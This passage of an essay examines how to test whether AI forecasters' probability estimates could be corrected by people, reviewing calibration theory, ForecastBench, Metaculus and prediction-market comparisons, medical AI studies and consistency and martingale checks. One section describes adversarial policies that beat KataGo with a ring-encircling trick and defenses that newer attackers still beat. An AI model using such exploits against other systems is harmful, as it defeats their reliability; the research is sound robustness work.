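The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and Nature. Suppose the forecaster knows which processes could produce the weather and the odds of Nature choosing each one. He can then calculate the true probabilities and pass. A minimax theorem shows that when both players may randomize, it doesn't matter who commits first. So some randomized forecasting method must also pass without any knowledge of Nature's choice.

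These results show what is possible in principle, and they require the forecaster to know the test. *Any Inspection is Manipulable* shows that a forecaster can pass every calibration test a computer could run at once, but no computer could carry out the method. Making ignorant forecasts calibrated is much easier, so a company that advertises only its system's calibration tells us very little about what the system knows.

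Calibrated forecasts are still of some use. According to *Proper Calibeating*, calibration under the Brier score carries over to every bounded proper scoring rule. So whatever decisions people face, they won't do better in the long run by treating a calibrated forecaster's 60% chance of rain as some other number. But they may well do better with a forecaster who can tell wet days from dry ones.

### What a rival forecaster changes

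Suppose a fair coin toss each morning decides whether the chance of rain is 10% or 90%. To anyone who can't see the coin, this is indistinguishable from a 50% chance every day. Testing a forecaster on his own therefore gives no grounds to reject him for saying 50%.

The difference shows up when we compare the forecaster with a rival who sees the coin and so says 10% or 90%. For each of them, we multiply together the probabilities they gave to what actually happened. The ratio of the rival's product to the forecaster's, called the likelihood ratio, grows by about 0.37 nats a day, so it passes 20 after about eight days. If the rival bet at the forecaster's odds, her money would grow by the same factor.

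In *Comparative Testing of Experts*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) turned this idea into a test with a fixed time limit. They explain that it works because Nature's lottery is no longer equivalent to a single process once one of the experts knows its result. Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2017) summarize the guarantee in *On comparison of expert*: if one expert knows the true process and the other doesn't, either the test identifies the informed one, or the other's forecasts were so close to hers that it hardly matters whose we use.

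Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, compare rivals by sorting the questions by both forecasts at once. If one expert repeatedly gives a rise in unemployment a 40% chance when the other gives it 30%, then unemployment can't rise both 40% and 30% of the time on those occasions. At least one of them must fail. They call this test cross-calibration. A forecaster who knows the true chances is certain to pass, whatever the others do, while an ignorant one will fail except under a set of processes that is "small" in a topological sense. (That doesn't tell us how likely such processes are in practice.)

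This is close to a direct test of efficiency, because it checks whether the system's probabilities are right given what the humans said. The system in the 90/70 example would fail it. The human would also fail if we used her first estimates, since the system's answer is right 79% of the time when she gives it a 30% chance. A forecaster can therefore be better than its rival and still fail the test.

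The protection depends on the experts announcing their forecasts simultaneously, because otherwise the ignorant one could copy. The strongest results also need one expert who knows the true chances, and there may be no such expert among AI systems and people. Feinberg and Stewart show that even when both forecasters are ignorant, they will almost never both pass a stricter version of the test, but this version also fails some forecasters who do know the true chances. Sorting questions by both forecasts also requires a lot of data. With ten ranges of probability for each forecaster, there are 100 combinations, so 1,000 questions leave an average of only ten in each.

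Suppose two forecasters disagree on ten questions, neither says 0% or 100%, and they agree on everything afterwards. The ten answers might favor the wrong forecaster by luck, and later answers can't correct this because both forecasters give the same estimates. Kavaler and Smorodinsky prove that in such cases, a test with no chance of picking the wrong forecaster must sometimes be inconclusive.

A test of efficiency compares the system with the people who try to correct it. They need to know something about the question that isn't in the system's forecasts or the past outcomes, but they don't need to know the true chances or be better forecasters. If they have no such information, an ignorant system can pass, and it is efficient relative to them. If they are betting on the weather and can see the sky, the system will fail once they have bet on enough days, provided it can't see their bets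 before it gives its probabilities.

Without a suitable rival, we can ask a forecaster for more than one number at a time. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, note that some tests defeat ignorant forecasters, but only by using predictions that depend on data nobody has seen yet. For example, we might ask a system today what chance of recession it will give in June if unemployment rises in March, and what chance if it falls. Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues (2010), in *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations*, instead have the expert name a date by which he will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction about future frequencies. This test defeats an ignorant expert, but only if we limit the theories he may propose to ones he could learn from data.

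## What comparisons of human and machine estimates have found

Most studies of human and machine estimates compare their accuracy. Far fewer test whether the less accurate side could still have corrected the other. Two of the clearest examples of the second kind come from economics and business and don't involve AI.

### Inflation and sales forecasts

Staff at the Federal Reserve forecast American inflation before each meeting on interest rates, and the Fed keeps these forecasts secret for about five years. Romer and Romer (2000), in *Federal Reserve Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates*, compared them with commercial forecasts for the same quarters, using a regression with unconstrained weights on the two forecasts. The Fed's forecast got a weight near one and the commercial forecast got a weight near zero, so anyone who had both could have ignored the commercial one. Commercial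 forecasters also revised their figures after the Fed changed interest rates, as if the change had revealed part of what the Fed knew.

The Fed's forecasts therefore encompassed the commercial ones. This doesn't quite show efficiency, because the commercial forecasters never saw the Fed's figure and so couldn't try to correct it.

The Fed's advantage also didn't last. The original data covered 1970 to 1991. When D'Agostino and Whelan repeated the comparison for 1992 to 2001 in *Federal Reserve Information During the Great Moderation*, the Fed was more accurate only about inflation, and only over a very short horizon. Both sets of forecasts also did much worse than before relative to naive forecasts. Anyone who relied on the Fed's earlier record in 1995 would have overestimated its advantage.

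Company sales forecasts come closer to a direct test of efficiency, because people see the system's estimate and can change it. A simple program typically projects each product's sales from its past sales, and a planner then adjusts the figure for factors missing from that history, such as a coming promotion. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies. At three of the companies, the adjustments improved accuracy on average, so those systems weren't efficient relative to their planners.

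Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy most, while small ones often reduced it, probably because planners made large changes when they knew something specific and small ones when they had no specific reason. Fildes and colleagues also found that upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones, and more often went in the wrong direction. The planners were too optimistic, so their final figures had a predictable error of their own.

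The fourth company's system may not have been efficient either. Suppose a program forecasts sales of 100 units, a planner raises this to 150, and the company sells 120. Her adjustment made the forecast worse, but she was right that the program's figure was too low. If planners often overshoot like this, applying only part of each adjustment would produce more accurate forecasts than the program's.

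### Level with the superforecasters

ForecastBench is the best-known comparison of language models with people. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the benchmark's top system, built by Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters (one-sided p = 0.41), as were submissions from xAI and Google DeepMind (p-values between 0.14 and 0.16). Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, and 17 submissions did so on dataset questions. The institute said the results were more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

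The AI systems have gained ground quickly. In April, Good Judgment put the superforecasters at 80.3 on market questions and the nearest AI at 75.8. By August, according to Dominus, the superforecasters stood at 75.6 and Cassi's system at 76.6. The superforecasters' score fell even though their forecasts hadn't changed, because the benchmark rescales its scores as the pool of questions gets harder. Scores from different dates therefore aren't comparable.

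We can't tell from these standings whether the superforecasters could correct the estimates of Cassi's system, because the two never answered the same questions. The superforecasters' 57 resolved market questions all come from one round in July 2024, while AI entries have answered up to 3,076 questions from other rounds.

When people and a system answer the same questions, a tie is evidence against efficiency. An efficient system's average squared error is lower than people's by the average squared difference between their estimates, so a system that only ties with people can't be efficient relative to them unless the two always agree. A simple correction is to average the two forecasts. The Brier score of the average is the mean of the two scores minus a quarter of the average squared difference between the forecasts, so if two equally accurate forecasters disagree, their average will score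 better than either.

*AIA Forecaster* offers a case to apply this to. On 498 ForecastBench questions, its system scored 0.1076 and the superforecasters' median scored 0.1110. If the system were efficient relative to that median, their average squared disagreement would be about 0.0034, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 6 percentage points. That would be remarkably close for people and a machine who researched the questions separately. If the typical gap were 15 points instead, the average of the two forecasts would score about 0.104, better than either. (The difference of 0.0034 is itself uncertain, so this is only a rough guide.)

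The tie might also overstate the system's accuracy, because researchers ran it after the answers were known and had to keep later news out of its searches. They estimated that about 1.65% of search results revealed something about the answers. Removing every response that their automatic checker flagged only changed the score of a simplified version of the system from 0.1159 to 0.1161. But when the researchers audited 502 cases by hand, they found that the checker had missed 9 of the 25 leaks, so some leaks probably still improve the score.

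Leaks can be far more common than this. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) saved web search results while questions were still open, then repeated the searches after the answers were known. For up to 92% of the questions, the new results all but revealed the outcome, even though the searches were supposed to exclude later pages. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, concluded that nobody had yet tested a claim of parity with superforecasters rigorously enough to rule out leaks or luck, though *AIA Forecaster* had come closest.

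### Tournaments on events still to come

Forecasting tournaments avoid leaked answers because nobody knows the answers when the forecasts are made. In Metaculus's contest for the second quarter of 2025, the bot team trailed the Pro team by 20.03 points per question (95% interval 11.41 to 28.63). By spring 2026, the gap had narrowed to 1.25 points.

In the spring, the Pros outscored the bots on 64% of questions, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins. The two teams may have been good at different kinds of questions. The bots were ahead by 3.47 points on numerical questions but behind by 2.51 on yes-or-no questions and 5.02 on multiple-choice ones, although Metaculus warns that these samples are small.

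Metaculus published these results as a contest, but the same forecasts could also be used to test efficiency. We would average the two teams' probabilities and check whether the average scores better than the bots. It probably would, because the teams' scores were close. The logarithmic score of an averaged probability is never worse than the average of the two separate scores, and is better whenever the teams gave different probabilities to what happened.

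On September 5, 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. AIs also came second and fifth out of hundreds of entrants, and humans came third and fourth. The Hindustan Times reports that the winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it and beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

The result is impressive, but the cup compares only accuracy, and in a field of hundreds the winner probably had some luck. The human entrants weren't necessarily the best available, and no question ran longer than about four months. A forecaster at one of the startups thinks people are still better at forecasting years ahead, but nobody has been able to test this properly.

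Telling the Future, a newsletter whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, describes such tournament wins as closer to exhibition results than to strict head-to-head tests. Its author also says that AI forecasters still can't open some web pages that people can read, sometimes misapply the rules of probability or put too much weight on their own reasoning, and miss connections that another forecaster would make. A person who could read the system's reasoning might catch such errors, but the tournaments give people no chance to.

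### Adding a forecast to a market price

Prediction markets make it easier to test whether people can correct a system's estimates, because every question has a price at every moment. If a system scores worse than the price, anyone who can look up the price can improve on the system's estimates. Dominus found that 204 of the 273 entries on ForecastBench's leaderboard did no better on market questions than the price they had been shown, so those entries fail even the weakest test of efficiency relative to people who can see the market.

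Dominus also tested 527 entries against a tougher standard, the price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days more recent. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the price and none was significantly better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest to being significantly better. They beat the price by 0.022 and 0.017 on the Brier score, with uncorrected p-values of 0.004 and 0.017 respectively.

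Dominus argues that these two need no correction because other people had already singled them out. That seems fair for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark from the start, but less convincing for Cassi's system, which attracted attention because it had ranked first on largely the same questions.

A forecaster can also lose to the price and still improve it. In *AIA Forecaster*, the researchers found the weighted average of the system's forecast and the market price that best fitted the outcomes. They did this for two sets of questions:

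| | 1,610 questions from busy markets | 76 ForecastBench market questions |
|---|---|---|
| System's Brier score | 0.126 | 0.075 |
| Market price's Brier score | 0.111 | 0.097 |
| Weight on the system | 33% | 87% |
| Weight on the price | 67% | 14% |
| Weighted average's Brier score | 0.106 | 0.079 |

In the busy markets, the price was more accurate than the system, but a combination of the two was more accurate than either. Neither was therefore efficient relative to someone who could see both. The sample covered 322 markets on five dates each, so it is effectively smaller than the number of estimates suggests, but even the low end of the interval for the system's weight in the combination was 12%.

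The 76 ForecastBench questions are far too few to show that the market price added nothing to the system's forecasts, since the interval for the price's weight ran from zero to 58%. The system had also seen the price when it scored 0.075, and it scored 0.085 without it.

Much weaker models can also improve existing forecasts. In *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) asked four openly available language models to forecast 4,974 questions without searching the web. Each question already had a forecast from a market, a crowd or a statistical model. The best model's Brier score was about 25% worse than the existing forecasts' after recalibration. Even so, adding the models' forecasts lowered the error by 3.35% (95% interval 1.80% to 4.90%), from about 0.076 to 0.073. The models helped more on questions where few people had traded or forecast.

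Tiwari and colleagues also showed the models the existing forecast first, and the value the models added fell by about half. Such anchoring may affect people too, which is another reason to record their own estimates first.

Vaticinus Research (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, found from 25 rounds of ForecastBench and 370,972 forecasts that adding a leading model's forecast to the market price improved the logarithmic score by only about 0.001 nats per question. Newer models did no better than those of 2024. The improvement from superforecasters was about 0.09 nats. A bettor using this information against the market would need about 700 questions to double her money with the models' forecasts, and about eight with the superforecasters'.

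The human figure comes from 23 people and 56 questions in the July 2024 round. The superforecasters beat the price in that same round, so the two findings largely rest on the same evidence. The figure for models mostly describes general-purpose ones. Specialized systems that do their own research seemed to add slightly more, but Vaticinus Research considers that result fragile. The paper is a preprint, and Vaticinus also develops its own forecasting systems.

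The conflict with Tiwari and colleagues may be smaller than it appears. They pooled four models and saw the largest gains in thin markets, while Vaticinus added one model at a time and studied prices that were already good. Both found that the models contributed little.

The most recent test is Tao and colleagues' set of 150 questions from the Polymarket and Kalshi prediction markets, opened in September 2026. They excluded events with market probabilities near 0% or 100%. On the 144 questions they could score, every model was less accurate than the market, and combining a model's forecast with the market price was no more accurate than using the price alone. An improvement of 3% could easily go undetected in a sample of this size.

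In the same study, where models fell far behind the market, public information they had missed accounted for nearly three times as much of the gap as information they had misread. Switching to a different search service changed a model's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the difference between the best and worst models. Anyone who has read an article the model missed can correct its forecast without special skill.

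Another AI may be a poor substitute for a human checker. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between different models' forecasting errors. By the usual formula, three such models count as only about 1.2 independent ones (the paper gives 1.3). In the same study, the Metaculus community had a Brier score of 0.084 (lower is better), and the best model tested had 0.161. The specialized systems now winning tournaments are much stronger than that model.

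Market prices are also becoming a less purely human benchmark, because AI systems now trade in these markets. According to the Hindustan Times, one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months. One big winner among many traders proves little, but if AIs make money this way, they also make prices more accurate and therefore harder for later systems to beat.

### What doctors notice

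A doctor's judgment can add useful information to an algorithm's estimates even when the algorithm is more accurate than the doctor. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) showed this for emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or gut. Hospitals often decide which of these patients can safely go home using the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which combines blood tests, blood pressure and a few other facts.

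The researchers paired patients who were alike on the score and then swapped the doctors' decisions within pairs at random. Suppose a doctor admits one patient in a pair and sends the other home. If she has used only the score's inputs, her choices should fit the patients' outcomes no better than the swapped ones. The real decisions fitted better, so the doctors had noticed something that the score left out, even though the score was arguably more accurate than they were. An algorithm that read the whole medical record might have captured it too, so the study shows a gap only in this tool.

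*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) tests whether human forecasts still vary with the outcome among cases that look alike to the algorithms. The paper applied this method to chest X-rays, where the algorithms often did better than the radiologists on average. But the radiologists' judgments could improve the predictions for nearly 30% of patients, which average accuracy alone would not have shown, and the method could identify these patients in advance.

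Both studies used algorithms that predate today's language models. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) combined 40,762 diagnoses by physicians with those of five language models on 2,133 written cases. Mixed groups of physicians and models outperformed physicians alone and models alone because the two made different kinds of error, so those models weren't efficient relative to the physicians. But the models date from 2024 or earlier, so we can't assume that physicians would add as much to current ones.

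These results come from statistical combinations, in which a formula sets how much weight each side gets. Doctors who do the weighing themselves do worse. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave professional radiologists an AI's predictions, the patient's history, both or neither. The history improved their diagnoses, but the AI's predictions did not reliably do so. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own reading of the image, and they treated the two as independent although both came from the same image.

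Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with an AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39) than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was the better of the two, and to outperform the human alone when the human was.

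The experiments measured how well people combined their own judgment with the AI's, which depends on their skill at weighing evidence as well as on what they know. As in the 90/70 example, people can have useful information even when they combine it too poorly to improve on the AI. The statistical combinations are therefore better evidence than the meta-analysis of whether the AI's estimates are efficient, because they don't penalize people for weighing their own information badly. The meta-analysis is more relevant to a company choosing how to organize its staff.

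### Errors that Go players can see

Programs that play the board game Go are far stronger than any human. One of them, KataGo, estimates its probability of winning after each move.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to find KataGo's weaknesses. The program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman strength, although amateurs can beat it. Its main strategy is to get KataGo to form a ring of stones and then slowly surround the ring. A human player can see that KataGo is about to lose the whole group, but KataGo doesn't defend it, and its estimated chance of winning stays very high until shortly before the capture.

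People can both recognize the trick and use it. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who co-wrote the paper, learned it from the attacking program and then won 14 of 15 games without computer help during play.

In these positions, a spectator who knows the trick can correct KataGo's win estimate by an enormous amount. The positions hardly ever arise in normal games, so KataGo's estimates can be excellent on a random sample of positions from those games and still be terrible on the ones an opponent chooses.

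In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defenses: a version of KataGo that had trained on ring positions, a program they put through repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and one they built with a different type of neural network. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers still won most of their games against each one, usually with variations on the same trick. A developer who checked a repaired program only against the old attack could easily have believed the problem was solved.

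The table lists these comparisons by what each one tested.

| Domain | Human benchmark | Criterion tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US inflation, 1970–1991 | Commercial forecasters | Whether their forecasts improve on the Fed's | They added almost nothing |
| US inflation, 1992–2001 | Commercial forecasters | Average accuracy | The Fed led only over very short horizons |
| Company sales | Planners who saw the system's forecast | Whether their corrections help | They helped in three of four companies |
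| ForecastBench, July 2026 | Superforecasters' 2024 forecasts | Average accuracy | Roughly level |
| Metaculus tournament, spring 2026 | Team of ten Pros | Average accuracy | Roughly level |
| Metaculus Cup, summer 2026 | Hundreds of entrants | Final ranking | AIs came first, second and fifth |
| Busy prediction markets, 2025 | Market price | Whether each improves on the other | The price was more accurate, and each improved on the other |
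| Markets, crowds and statistical forecasts | The existing forecast | Whether weaker models improve on it | They reduced the error by 3.35% |
| ForecastBench market questions, 2024–2026 | Market price | Information added to the price | Models added almost none, and superforecasters much more in one round |
| Polymarket and Kalshi, September 2026 | Market price | Accuracy, and whether blending helps | Models trailed, and blending didn't beat the price |
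| Gut bleeding | Emergency doctors | Information beyond the score's inputs | The doctors had some |
| Chest X-rays | Radiologists | Information beyond the algorithms' predictions | They could improve predictions for nearly 30% of patients |
| Written medical cases | Physicians | Whether combining diagnoses helps | Mixed groups beat physicians alone and models alone |
| 106 experiments on various tasks | People assisted by an AI | Accuracy of the pair against the better of the two | The pair did worse on average |
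| Go positions chosen by an attacker | Players who know the trick | Predictable error in win estimates | Very large, and newly trained attackers beat three defenses |

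## Checking estimates that humans cannot assess

In all of these comparisons, either the correct answers became known or a person could see the mistake, as a Go player who knows the trick can. But people also want to use very capable systems on questions where neither will happen soon. For example, a system might estimate the chance that a new type of reactor will leak within 60 years, or that a 10,000-page proof contains a gap.

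### Passing by default

If we know nothing about a subject, we can't predict the direction of anyone's errors in it, so any system might count as efficient relative to us.

Whether this happens depends on what we believed beforehand. Suppose a system estimates the probability that newly designed molecules will bind to a certain protein, but its estimates are pure noise. It gives 90% a quarter of the time and 10% otherwise, whatever the molecule. A chemist can't assess individual molecules, but she knows that 30% of designs like these bind. If she also knows that the estimates contain no information, she expects every 90% estimate to be 60 points too high and every 10% estimate to be 20 points too low. Anyone else with a definite prior would also expect noise like this to be too extreme.

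Suppose instead that she gives a 50% chance that the estimates are noise and a 50% chance that they are calibrated. A calibrated system would also give an estimate of 90% a quarter of the time, since 1/4 × 90% + 3/4 × 10% = 30%, so she can't tell from that estimate which type of system she has. She therefore puts the chance halfway between 90% and 30%, at 60%, and expects the estimate to be 30 points too high. Her prior stops the system from passing by default, but she will also judge a perfectly calibrated system to be inefficient until she has evidence that its estimates are more than noise.

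A layperson who has never heard of the protein may have no settled prior for the share of designs that bind, which for all he knows could be anything from 0% to 100%. The system's 90% is too high under some priors and too low under others, so he can't predict the direction of its error, and even noise is efficient relative to him. If he is instead sure only that the share is between 20% and 60%, he can tell that a random estimate of 90% is at least 30 points too high, but he can't predict the direction of the error when a system picks 30% or 50% at random.

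When experts find nothing to correct, the estimates may be good, or the experts may be unable to judge them. We can test whether they can spot errors by planting some. For example, we could take 200 of the system's estimates, move 100 of them up or down by 20 points, and ask the experts which ones are wrong and in which direction. If they catch most of the planted errors and object to few of the other estimates, then their finding nothing to correct is some evidence that the estimates are good, but it isn't evidence if they do no better than chance.

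### Answers that contradict each other

We can sometimes tell that at least one of several answers is wrong without knowing any of the right answers. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) built a general method on this idea in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. They ask a system several related questions separately and look for answers that can't all be right.

*Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026) gives an example about which party will win the 2026 election for governor of New York. Three different language models each estimated the probability of one of the three possible outcomes, and their estimates of 83%, 26% and 24% add up to 133%. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if its outcome happens. If a system built from these models bought tickets at those prices, we could sell it one for each outcome, collect $1.33 and pay out $1.

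Exactly one of the three outcomes will happen, so the estimates should add up to 100%, and their total is 33 points too high. Someone with no settled opinion about New York politics can predict that error, but can't tell which estimate is responsible for it. The estimates are therefore not efficient relative to anyone who sees all three.

Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities avoids a guaranteed loss if and only if some probability distribution fits all of them. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes this theorem as a basis for testing AI models and measures a violation by the largest guaranteed profit per dollar staked, which a computer can find with a standard optimization method. In the New York example, this profit is 11 cents. If it is zero, no further test of the same answers can show that they break the laws of probability.

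Even very strong systems fail such checks. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any human. In a position with no pawns and no castling, rotating or reflecting the board can't change who should win. Leela scores positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), and on 200,000 random positions of this type, its score changed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases. A novice who couldn't evaluate these positions would still know that at least one of the two scores was wrong. A program that searched for contradictions found up to nine times as many large ones as random sampling did, so a system that passes a random check may still fail a targeted search.

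The method also works where people disagree about the right answer. When Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo to make bail decisions, it refused bail in 78 of 1,560 cases where it would have granted it if the suspect's criminal record had been worse.

In the same study, GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to less than 80% or more than 120% in 10.9% of pairs. Instructing the model to consider both questions together reduced this to 2.9%, but its answers to reworded versions of the same question became slightly less consistent.

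Results for later models are mixed. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) describes logical consistency as largely mature in most of the models it tested, but *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) found many contradictions in forecasts from GPT-5.1 with web search. Both findings may be right, because a model can identify how two questions are related and still give contradictory answers when it answers them separately.

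### Consistent and badly wrong

Consistency is some evidence of accuracy. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) ran ten types of check on a range of language models. On questions from forecasting platforms, violations of the rule for conditional probabilities correlated at 0.92 with the models' Brier scores, so less consistent models were also less accurate. But on questions generated from news articles, the correlation was −0.36 for the simplest check, which compares the probabilities a model gives to an event and its opposite. Paleka and colleagues also note that consistency and accuracy correlate partly because better models are better at both.

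Making a forecaster more consistent doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove one type of contradiction, its accuracy didn't reliably improve. Yuan and colleagues compared several ways of reconciling GPT-5.1's forecasts:

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations where probabilities should add up to 100% | Change in violations where one event implies another |
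|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained to reconcile forecasts using their reasoning | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Nearest consistent set of probabilities | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Language model without special training | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

The last method removed every measured contradiction and made the forecasts worse.

In principle, the gap between consistency and accuracy can be much larger. Imagine a system with an excellent model of two-party elections that has swapped the names of the parties. When party A has a 90% chance of winning, it gives A 10% and B 90%. Swapping the names throughout doesn't affect the logic, so its probabilities still add up to 100%, its conditional probabilities fit together, and nobody can make a guaranteed profit by betting against it. Yet on these elections its Brier score averages 0.9 × 0.81 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.73.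 The same system with the names correct would score 0.09, and always saying 50% would score 0.25.

Anyone who knows something about the parties would notice the problem at once, but someone with no view about them wouldn't. This system would therefore pass if we used only consistency checks on questions we can't assess.

### Predictable changes of mind

We can also look for errors in how a system revises its estimates, which should form a martingale if the system is efficient.

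In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2021) derived a simple test from this property. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a probability over time. The uncertainty of a probability p is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For an ideal Bayesian, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

To see why, let p be today's probability and p′ tomorrow's. Since the expected value of p′ is p, the expected movement is

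E[(p′ − p)²] = E[p′²] − p².

The expected fall in uncertainty is

p − p² − E[p′ − p′²] = E[p′²] − p²,

which is the same. In an example from Augenblick and Rabin's 2019 working paper, someone watches two fair coin tosses and estimates the chance of two heads:

| Tosses | Estimate over time | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25%, 50%, 100% | 5/16 |
| Heads, tails | 25%, 50%, 0% | 5/16 |
| Tails, heads | 25%, 0%, 0% | 1/16 |
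| Tails, tails | 25%, 0%, 0% | 1/16 |

The average movement is 3/16, which is also the initial uncertainty, 0.25 × 0.75.

A single question can be enough to reject the claim that a system updates like an ideal Bayesian, even if we know nothing about the subject or the answer. If an ideal Bayesian starts at 50%, the sum of the squared changes in its probability by the time the answer is known averages 0.25 and has less than a 5% chance of exceeding 2.69. A system that swings between 40% and 60% every day adds 0.04 a day, so it would pass that limit in about ten weeks.

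The working paper applied the test to forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events by more than 3,000 people. These forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. Estimates from an algorithm that predicted baseball games moved slightly too little, and prices in a large sports betting market moved by about the right amount.

The test can't detect errors in revisions that start at exactly 50%, because the two measures are then equal whatever happens next. A system that always moved from 50% to 75% would pass, though checking its average revision would reveal the error. Estimates of a number are harder to test than probabilities, because the system must also report how uncertain it is. An estimate that keeps jumping between 1 and 99 would be absurd if the answer must lie between 0 and 100, but could be reasonable if the answer might be anywhere from −1,000 to 1,000.

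He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, used a related test on language models' reasoning. They asked whether a model's initial opinion predicts how the opinion will change, using the regression

change = β₀ + β₁ × initial probability.

For an ideal Bayesian, β₁ is zero. If it is 0.1, a model that starts at 80% will on average move up by 4 points more, or down by 4 points less, than one that starts at 40%. Another model read the reasoning and judged what probability it expressed at each stage. He and colleagues tested six models on forecasting, contested opinions and the acceptance of scientific papers, each under three sets of instructions. When the models reasoned step by step, β₁ was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations. (*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the martingale condition to a model's successive answers instead.)

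They call this pattern belief entrenchment, because the models tended to move further in the direction they already favored. A positive β₁ doesn't by itself show that the reasoning did harm, because the initial opinions might have been too cautious. But on forecasting questions, He and colleagues found that more predictable revisions went with worse Brier scores, which suggests that overconfident final opinions were at least part of the problem. The models they tested, such as GPT-4o and Llama 4, are now well behind the best ones.

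A system can pass all of these tests even if its estimates are uninformative or wrong. If its estimate is 50% every day, the estimate never moves and never becomes more certain, so the system passes. A system that tosses a coin to decide whether to go from 50% to 60% or to 40% also passes, because its movement and its reduction in uncertainty are both 0.01, as the theorem requires. The system that swapped the parties passes too, because its estimate of 1 − p moves as much as the correct p and is equally uncertain, so its error could be detected only from the election results.

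### Assuming that the other questions are alike

A system's success on questions we can check does not by itself justify assuming that it does equally well on the rest. Suppose we give an 80% chance that a system is accurate on everything and a 20% chance that it is accurate only on the types of question we can check. We would expect the same results under both explanations on every question we check, so the probabilities stay at 80% and 20% however many of those questions the system gets right.

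If a system's one-year forecasts have a predictable error, the system is not efficient about forecasts in general. But success on one-year forecasts can't confirm that its 30-year forecasts are efficient.

He et al. found that when models reasoned step by step, their revisions were much more predictable on contested opinions, where β₁ averaged 0.103, than on forecasting questions, where it averaged 0.037. This is a reason for caution, because nobody could grade the answers on contested opinions.

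We can test the assumption on harder questions whose answers we have. Suppose a system's estimates are typically off by a predictable 1 point at one month, 2 points at one year and 4 points at five years. Someone who graded only the one-month forecasts would be too optimistic about the five-year ones, and we should expect the 30-year ones to be worse still. We can use the trend to guess the 30-year error, but the trend could change beyond the range of the data.

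Understanding how the system gets its answers also helps. *Towards formalizing universality* considers a program found by searching for whatever best predicts known answers. If the program works by deduction, we may be able to extract its assumptions. For example, it might predict Bob's poker hands by assuming that his eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying. If this assumption explains past hands well, it is probably true, and we can follow the deductions ourselves to reach conclusions about new hands. We then have to trust that Bob's eyes will still twitch more when he lies, but not that all of the program's outputs are correct.

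### Paying for a random sample of answers

Some questions can be checked individually, but checking all of them would be impractical. We can record the system's estimates for every question, then choose some questions at random and find their answers.

Suppose a system estimates the probability that each of 10,000 new materials has some useful property, and testing a material costs $1,000. Testing a random sample of 400 would cost $400,000 and let us measure the system's average error on the whole set to within about 5 percentage points. Because the sample is random, we don't have to assume that the untested materials are like the tested ones.

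The sample also helps people who had no settled prior. If 120 of the 400 materials have the property, these people learn that the overall share is about 30%, and they can then recognize uninformative estimates as too extreme.

A sample can't rule out rare but serious errors. If none of the 400 sampled estimates is badly wrong, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.75% of all the estimates are, but that still allows for about 75 bad ones in 10,000. We also can't use a sample to check estimates for questions we could never have included in it, such as how a particular war would have gone if it had started.

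Other questions can be graded once they resolve. Paleka and colleagues built 3,000 consistency checks from 900 questions that resolve in or before 2028, so we can already look for contradictions in a system's answers and will later learn how accurate they were. But we shouldn't grade such a set as the answers come in. Suppose a system correctly gives a 50% chance to each of 100 events happening by 2035. By 2028, perhaps 20 have happened and the other 80 questions are still open. All 20 resolved questions have the answer "yes", so the system wrongly looks far too pessimistic.

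### Judging with help

A person who can't assess an estimate alone may be able to assess it with help from other systems. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. The benchmark then becomes a human with two debaters instead of an unaided human.

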